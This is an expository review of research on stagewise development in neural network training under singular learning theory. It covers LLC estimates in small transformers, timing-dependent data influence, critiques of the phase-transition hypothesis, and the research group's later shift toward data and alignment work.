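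Wang and colleagues also found a circuit that the earlier study had missed. They estimated each head's LLC on text generated by a one-layer model, which can represent only simple multigrams. Around LM3, the first-layer multigram heads' LLCs on this text began to fall relative to their LLCs on ordinary text. Wang and colleagues proposed that these heads were forgetting simple patterns and starting to pass information to the second layer.

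To test this, they examined a second-layer head that matches brackets. They replaced its input from the first-layer multigram heads with an average that carried no information about the particular text. Late in training, this raised the loss on nested brackets, such as a quotation inside parentheses, but had little effect on unnested ones. The dependence appeared about when they had predicted. The connections between the two groups of heads also strengthened together during LM4.

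The stage named after induction heads therefore includes the growth of at least one other circuit. In-context learning also develops at different times in the two induction heads. A stage of the whole model is a period in which several structures change at different times, and researchers name it only for what they happened to measure. The finer estimates have the same basic weakness as the coarse ones, since nobody knows the true values. Wang and colleagues trust the order of the heads more than the numbers.

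### When training examples matter most

If training passes through transitions, the effect of a training example should depend on when it appears in training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) derived such a prediction from the theory in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. They define the influence of one example on another as the change in expected loss on the second when the first gets slightly more weight in training. This equals minus the covariance of the two losses across the posterior, so examples help each other when their losses rise and fall together.

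Suppose that the posterior is in the middle of a transition, with a share p of its probability in region U and the rest in region V. The covariance is then

average covariance within the regions + p(1 − p)(a_U − a_V)(b_U − b_V),

where a and b are the average losses on the two examples in each region. If the transition lowers both losses by 1, the second term is 0.09 when p is 0.1 and rises to 0.25 when p is 0.5. Influence can therefore peak in the middle of a transition, most strongly for examples on which the two solutions differ most. If the transition lowers one loss and raises the other, the term is negative, and the influence can change sign.

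Lee and colleagues first tested this in a two-layer linear network that learned the features of objects such as dogs, sparrows and pines. The network separated animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. Giving the dog example extra weight helped the network learn about sparrows during the first separation but hindered it during the second. Influence peaked as each new distinction emerged. Retraining without the dog example gave a similar pattern. When they removed the dog example for only 100 epochs at a time, the effect on cats was largest around epoch 6,000, when the estimated influence also peaked.

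The toy model confirms that timing matters, but it isn't a strong test of SLT. Lee and colleagues could derive the same pattern from existing equations for gradient descent in linear networks, which don't involve a posterior. Their sampler also stays close to a single checkpoint, while the prediction is about a posterior split between two solutions.

They next studied Pythia-14M, a public language model with 14 million parameters. Influence between tokens in induction patterns strengthened for some 30,000 steps, starting at about step 128, and then weakened. Opening and closing delimiters, such as brackets, helped each other very early in training but later hindered each other. The public checkpoints were too widely spaced to show in detail how induction heads form, so the researchers trained their own copy and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000. They measured influence on sequences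 of random tokens whose second half repeated the first. As the induction heads formed, influence jumped between repeated tokens but not between other tokens. A standard measure of induction heads started to rise just before the jump, so in this case influence was not an earlier sign of their formation.

The study's most useful experiment is an intervention. Lee and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter transformer several times with the same starting weights and the same order of data. In each run they quadrupled the weight on induction patterns during a different window of 500 steps. The results depended heavily on timing:

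| Window with extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| none | formed at about step 7,000 |
| before step 2,000 | formed late, or never became stable |
| steps 2,000–2,500 | little change in timing |
| from step 4,000 | formed as early as step 5,000 |

The estimated influence in the run without extra weight tracked these differences. Extra weight helped when influence between induction tokens was strengthening quickly, and hurt when the tokens were still interfering with each other. This is causal evidence that there is a period when the model is ready to learn induction. But the researchers changed the data, not the degeneracy of the loss landscape, so the experiment cannot show that degeneracy causes the stages. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that induction patterns are of little use to a model until it has learned some prerequisites.

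### Larger models and independent groups

If a stage is defined as a stretch between plateaus in the LLC curve, the largest model in which these studies show a sequence of stages is the language model with about 3 million parameters. Lee and colleagues matched changes in influence to the formation of a known circuit in Pythia-14M, but did not use the LLC to divide training into stages. Researchers have also estimated the LLC of much larger networks, but this shows only that the measurement can be run at that size.

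Hoogland co-wrote the 2023 post and all three papers, so the three studies are also not independent of one another or of the original proposal. Lee and colleagues cite other work using the same approach, including a study by Carroll and colleagues of how transformers select between algorithms, and studies of bracket matching and space counting in language models.

Some evidence for abrupt development comes from outside this line of work and doesn't rely on the LLC. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied shallow transformers on algorithmic tasks, where the loss often stays flat for a long time and then drops sharply. During the plateau, the models often develop an interpretable partial solution. They also tend to repeat themselves in their outputs, and their internal representations of different tokens become nearly parallel. This supports the claim that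 important structure can form while the loss barely changes.

*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (2026) describes a transition in models that learn to predict line breaks. To do this, the models develop an internal count of characters. Disabling the part of the internal state that holds this count has no effect early in training, but does increasing damage as the structure forms. During the transition, the loss landscape briefly curves downwards in one direction, and the updates to the attention weights are confined to a few directions. These are signs that training is escaping a saddle point, where the loss is flat but not at a minimum. Starting from smaller weights slows the transition. Gradient descent alone could produce such a transition, without a corresponding shift in a Bayesian posterior.

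## Are these real phase transitions, and do they capture enough?

If gradient descent alone could produce the line-break transition, SLT needs further justification as the theory of such events. Critics of the programme, several of them sympathetic to it, have asked for that justification, and have also asked whether transitions deserve so much attention.

### One run and a whole posterior

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on mathematical theories of learning, reviewed the 2023 post by Hoogland and colleagues for LessWrong's retrospective on that year. Kosoy calls the agenda one of the most interesting in alignment but says that SLT doesn't explain how ideal Bayesian inference relates to SGD, or what sets neural networks apart from other singular models. Exact Bayesian inference is computationally intractable, so no practical training method uses it. Kosoy suggests extending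 the theory to a tractable algorithm, such as SGD itself or a Markov chain method that converges to the posterior. Some geometric quantity might then determine how long convergence takes, much as the learning coefficient determines how many samples learning requires.

Proponents of the hypothesis have acknowledged that a single training run has no phase transitions in the physicist's sense. They link training to phase transitions in the posterior through the loss landscape that the two share. This makes a link plausible but doesn't guarantee one, because the two processes can respond to different features of the landscape. A ridge of high loss between two solutions has no effect on their shares of the posterior, but it can stop SGD, which has to travel from one to the other. In the polygon network, SGD never made the jump from pentagon to hexagon that the posterior makes.

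In a LessWrong comment, Murfet explained how researchers could check the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis in larger networks. For large n, the LLC only really needs to rise from the first solution to the second. Researchers can estimate both values, although a proof would be hard outside toy models. Murfet considered Bayesian transitions in larger networks "not established yet" but was reasonably confident that they exist.

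Three stages of the small transformers don't meet this requirement, because their estimated LLC falls along with the loss. These stages have no Bayesian counterpart unless the estimates or the neglected constants are misleading.

Murfet told Filan on the podcast AXRP that the gap might matter less than it seems, for two reasons. First, the posterior's relative weighting of solutions is more likely to predict training when SGD could take either of two similar next steps than when the solutions lie far apart. Second, the LLC describes how the loss responds to small changes in the weights, a meaning that doesn't involve a posterior. If changes in the LLC keep matching structures that researchers can confirm by other means, Murfet expected the missing proof to seem "a little bit academic".

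That outcome would justify using the LLC as a measuring tool, but it would not confirm the conjecture. In deep linear networks, the estimated LLC jumps at each step of a stagewise process that theorists had already studied without SLT. A good measure of degeneracy should change at such steps whatever causes them.

### First-order or second-order?

The post's arguments about divergences and universality depend on the transitions being second-order, but the posterior's jump is first-order. According to IUPAC's chemical terminology entry *first-order phase transition*, two phases at such a transition have equal free energies, but the first derivatives of those energies are discontinuous.

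The polygon network shows the same pattern, with the number of samples, n, in place of temperature. Each further sample raises a region's free energy by about L + λ/n. At 445 samples, where the two regions' free energies are predicted to be equal, this increase is 0.084 for the pentagon and 0.067 for the hexagon. The lower of the two free energies is therefore continuous at that point, but its slope suddenly drops by a fifth.

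Murfet also classifies the posterior's jump as a first-order transition. Murfet places dynamical transitions in the theory of dynamical systems, or possibly in catastrophe theory, which studies how smooth changes in conditions cause sudden jumps. So neither of the two transitions that the programme compares is the kind that the post drew its arguments from.

This only slightly weakens the argument about detection. A first-order transition can be detected without divergences, because the LLC should jump when the posterior moves. It weakens the argument about universality more, because microscopic details stop mattering near a second-order transition but not near a first-order one such as ordinary boiling. If different networks develop similar circuits, the cause is probably something else, such as the data they share.

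### Finite data and inexact singularities

Dmitry Vaintrob's *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* makes an objection that would hold even if SGD were a perfect Bayesian learner. Vaintrob, who has used the LLC estimator in published research, accepts that SLT's formula is correct for any fixed network given enough samples. But the formula treats the number of parameters as fixed while the data grow without limit, and real networks have very many parameters. In the worst case, the number of samples needed to guarantee the prediction grows exponentially with some power of the parameter count.

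The theory also requires exact singularities. Suppose a loss is w⁴, which gives λ = 1/4, and a small imperfection in the architecture or data adds 0.001w². The exact λ is now 1/2, because w² outweighs w⁴ close enough to the minimum. But the posterior becomes narrow enough for this to matter only after roughly a million samples, and until then it behaves much as if λ were still 1/4. The theorem gives λ in the limit of infinite data, whereas behavior at realistic sample sizes depends on the approximate singularity. Vaintrob complains that researchers cite the theorem to support predictions based on approximate singularities, which it doesn't cover.

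Vaintrob acknowledges that worst cases often don't arise in practice, so the post adds two examples where the prediction seems to break down. One is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. Networks that learn it can show grokking, in which they fit the training examples long before they generalise to new ones. A mean-field theory, which treats neurons as independent draws from a common distribution, predicts the free energy, and experiments confirm this theory's prediction. To a first approximation, each neuron contributes a fixed amount to the free energy. This amount comes from an integral over the whole distribution rather than from a region around a singularity, and it isn't the rational number that SLT would require.

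The other example is a network of two weight matrices whose product has to match a target matrix. The result depends on the target's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches space in different directions. SLT's prediction requires some of these values to be exactly zero and the rest to be clearly above zero for the amount of data available. In trained networks, most of them shrink gradually, with the i-th value roughly i^(−α) and α between 0.3 and 0.5. For α = 0.4, the 100th value is 0.16, the 1,000th is 0.06 and the 10,000th is 0.03, so no clear gap separates zero from nonzero values. Vaintrob reports that SLT's prediction is then wrong even about the growth rate of the free energy, but omits most of the calculation.

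Murfet had conceded part of this in the AXRP interview. The formula leaves out lower-order terms, which could in principle prevent transitions even in toy systems, so whether transitions occur is an empirical question. The jump in the polygon network's posterior is the best available evidence against a general worry about asymptotics, but it doesn't address Vaintrob's objection because that network has only 18 parameters. A relevant test would need a large network whose free energy can also be calculated without SLT, as it can for modular addition.

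Vaintrob praises the experiments of Timaeus, the research organisation behind much of the developmental interpretability work, and proposes describing them in thermodynamic terms, with the LLC estimate as a heat capacity. Under this description, the stages found in small transformers would remain valid observations, but researchers could no longer assume that each stage is a move from one singularity to another. Vaintrob also compares the effect in modular addition to critical phenomena, which physicists associate with second-order transitions. The analogy in the 2023 post may therefore suit a theory of high-dimensional networks better than it suits SLT.

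### What the dispute over generalisation leaves standing

Joar Skalse, another alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that SLT does not explain why neural networks generalise. SLT shows that the posterior favours solutions with a low λ, but a low λ need not mean a simple function. Skalse's example is a model that learns polynomials. Its coefficient for x⁴ is a single parameter, the one for x³ is a product of two, and so on up to the constant term, a product of five. Given the single data point (1, 1), Skalse argued, the posterior will favour x⁴ over the constant function 1, although the constant is intuitively simpler.

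The example is weaker than it looks. If the loss covers only that one point, both solutions have λ = 1/2. If it covers many inputs, each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2, so both have λ = 5/2. x⁴ has an advantage only in the second case, and that advantage comes from the multiplicity, which affects the free energy much less than λ does. Skalse's general point still holds, because no theorem in SLT guarantees that a low λ corresponds to functions people would call simple.

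Skalse also complained that SLT does not account for how parameters map to functions. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that λ depends on this map as well as on the data and the prior. SLT does include a result about generalisation, which is that a Bayesian learner's expected excess error approaches λ/n, where n is the number of samples. For the hexagon, with λ = 8.5, this gives 0.0085 at 1,000 samples. Foré thought deep learning researchers were mostly interested in a different question.

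Murfet said that SLT comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than it seems to need can generalise at all, but is far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on the data that people care about. Murfet agreed that this second question is important and open, though SLT reduces much of it to asking why neural networks have a low λ on such data.

Little of the dispute affects stagewise development, since a network could pass through a series of clean transitions and still generalise badly. Skalse expected SLT to be useful for studying sudden shifts in training. Skalse's doubts about infinite data do apply, but Vaintrob's version is more developed. Skalse also argues that SLT's theorems assume a smoother loss than ReLU networks have, but the polygon network uses ReLU and its posterior still jumped.

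The criticism matters more for interpreting a rising LLC. A solution can require its parameters to be specified more precisely without computing anything a person would find more complicated. For example, attention heads that memorise common sequences have high LLCs. Describing training as progress "from simple to complex" is therefore justified only in the technical sense of needing more precise parameters.

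### How much happens in jumps?

Kosoy also questions the focus on transitions. SLT might explain generalisation whether or not transitions are common, and Kosoy would focus on generalisation because alignment methods have to keep working in new circumstances. Wentworth's case for studying transitions is that extrapolation fails at sudden changes, which doesn't depend on how common transitions are.

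Whether extrapolation fails depends on what observers measure. In grokking, as Barez and colleagues explain, the circuit that generalises grows gradually while test performance hardly changes, and performance jumps only when the circuit is complete and the network removes what it had memorised. They also describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads slowly develop induction-like behaviour and their contributions add up to a sharp change. Extrapolating from behaviour fails in these cases, but extrapolating from the right internal measurement might work. That is a good reason to monitor a network's internals, but the gradual growth counts against the idea that structure forms at the moment of the visible jump. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have, after training, matched changes in the LLC to known events but have not yet used it to predict a transition.

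Some apparent jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose a correct answer consists of ten tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability p. A gradual rise in p from 0.8 to 0.95 then raises the share of fully correct answers from 11 to 60 percent. Barez and colleagues conclude that this explains some reported jumps but not all, because sharp changes also appear in continuous measures and in the loss on individual examples.

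Smooth curves can also mislead, by averaging over many small jumps. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for these jumps with a method called POLCA. It tracks the loss on each example separately and divides every change in it among directions in parameter space. It uses the directions in which the loss curves most sharply at successive checkpoints, excluding any along which the loss did not fall overall. A direction's share is roughly the slope of the example's loss in that direction multiplied by the distance the parameters moved along it, with a correction for curvature. The method then groups examples whose shares change at similar times.

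Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this method on a model learning to add three-digit numbers. Groups of examples based on ordinary loss curves corresponded to the position of the digit the model was predicting. Groups based on single directions also picked out examples that involve carrying, a skill that did not show up in the ordinary curves. The method found interpretable groups in English text too, and the researchers conclude that models go through many breakthroughs that are not visible in the overall loss.

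They date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve accelerates most, and count it as hidden if this moment comes, on average, after the overall loss has flattened. Every curve has such a moment, even one that bends gently, so the definition can't distinguish a jump from steady improvement. Examples requiring the same skill also change together, which is better evidence for distinct events. Barez and colleagues cite similar evidence from a study of a million tokens across five training runs, in which the loss on individual tokens rose or fell suddenly at points that were consistent across runs. Neither result involves the LLC or a posterior, so they support the working hypothesis but not the conjecture about SLT.

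Other changes during training look gradual. Language models acquire linguistic knowledge early and quickly, while factual and commonsense knowledge builds up slowly. This slow accumulation could still consist of thousands of small jumps, one for each fact, but that would be the failure mode described in 2023 as "too frequent". Structures also keep changing after they form. Some induction heads later take on a different role in in-context learning, and an algorithm can persist while the components that carry it out are replaced. A list of transitions would therefore be an incomplete history of the finished network.

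Murfet argued on AXRP that most transitions must be local, which would explain why large models have smooth loss curves. If one part of a model has paused at a critical point while another is steadily memorising the names of US presidents, the total loss keeps falling and shows no plateau. Transitions that involve the whole model, such as the switch to in-context learning, would be rare. Murfet also mentioned preliminary results for GPT-2 Small, in which the stages looked broadly similar to those of the much smaller language model with 3 million parameters.

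The local version of the hypothesis is more plausible than one about the whole model, but also harder to refute, because a smooth curve for the whole model no longer counts against it. Its supporters need to say in advance which weights and which data should show a transition. The LLCs of single attention heads make such predictions possible.

### From transitions to data

The proponents now give transitions less prominence. In the same interview, in May 2024, Murfet said the larger aim was to learn how patterns in the data become structures in the model. Some patterns, such as arithmetic, help explain many observations, and a network may encode them deeply. Behaviour that developers add by fine-tuning may be shallower, and so more likely to break on new kinds of data. Murfet hoped that SLT could eventually distinguish deep structures from shallow ones. Stages still mattered to this plan,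 because the order in which a network learns should reveal which patterns in the data matter most.

In November 2024, on AXRP episode *38.2*, Hoogland introduced SLT as a theory that answers questions about generalisation, with applications to evaluations and interpretability. One application would be to tell whether good test results predict good behaviour after deployment. The group's 2025 position paper focused mainly on how data shape structure, which is closer to what Kosoy had recommended than to the emphasis of the 2023 post.

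Three of the post's four authors, Hoogland, Murfet and van Wingerden, co-founded Resolution, an alignment nonprofit that researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute launched as Sequent. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates its founding to June 2026. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Coefficient Giving has promised $108 million, and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs.

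Resolution is pursuing several approaches, including SLT, game theory and scalable oversight (the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves). Its founders write that SLT might show when to intervene in training to influence a model's behaviour ("the knobs"), but not what that behaviour should be (the settings). They also hope that learning theory will identify the most critical periods of training.

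In this plan, stages are periods when intervention works best, and they need not begin and end in phase transitions. The plan therefore assumes that the timing of an intervention matters, which is a weaker claim than the 2023 hypothesis. Lee and colleagues demonstrated that timing matters for induction heads in one small transformer.
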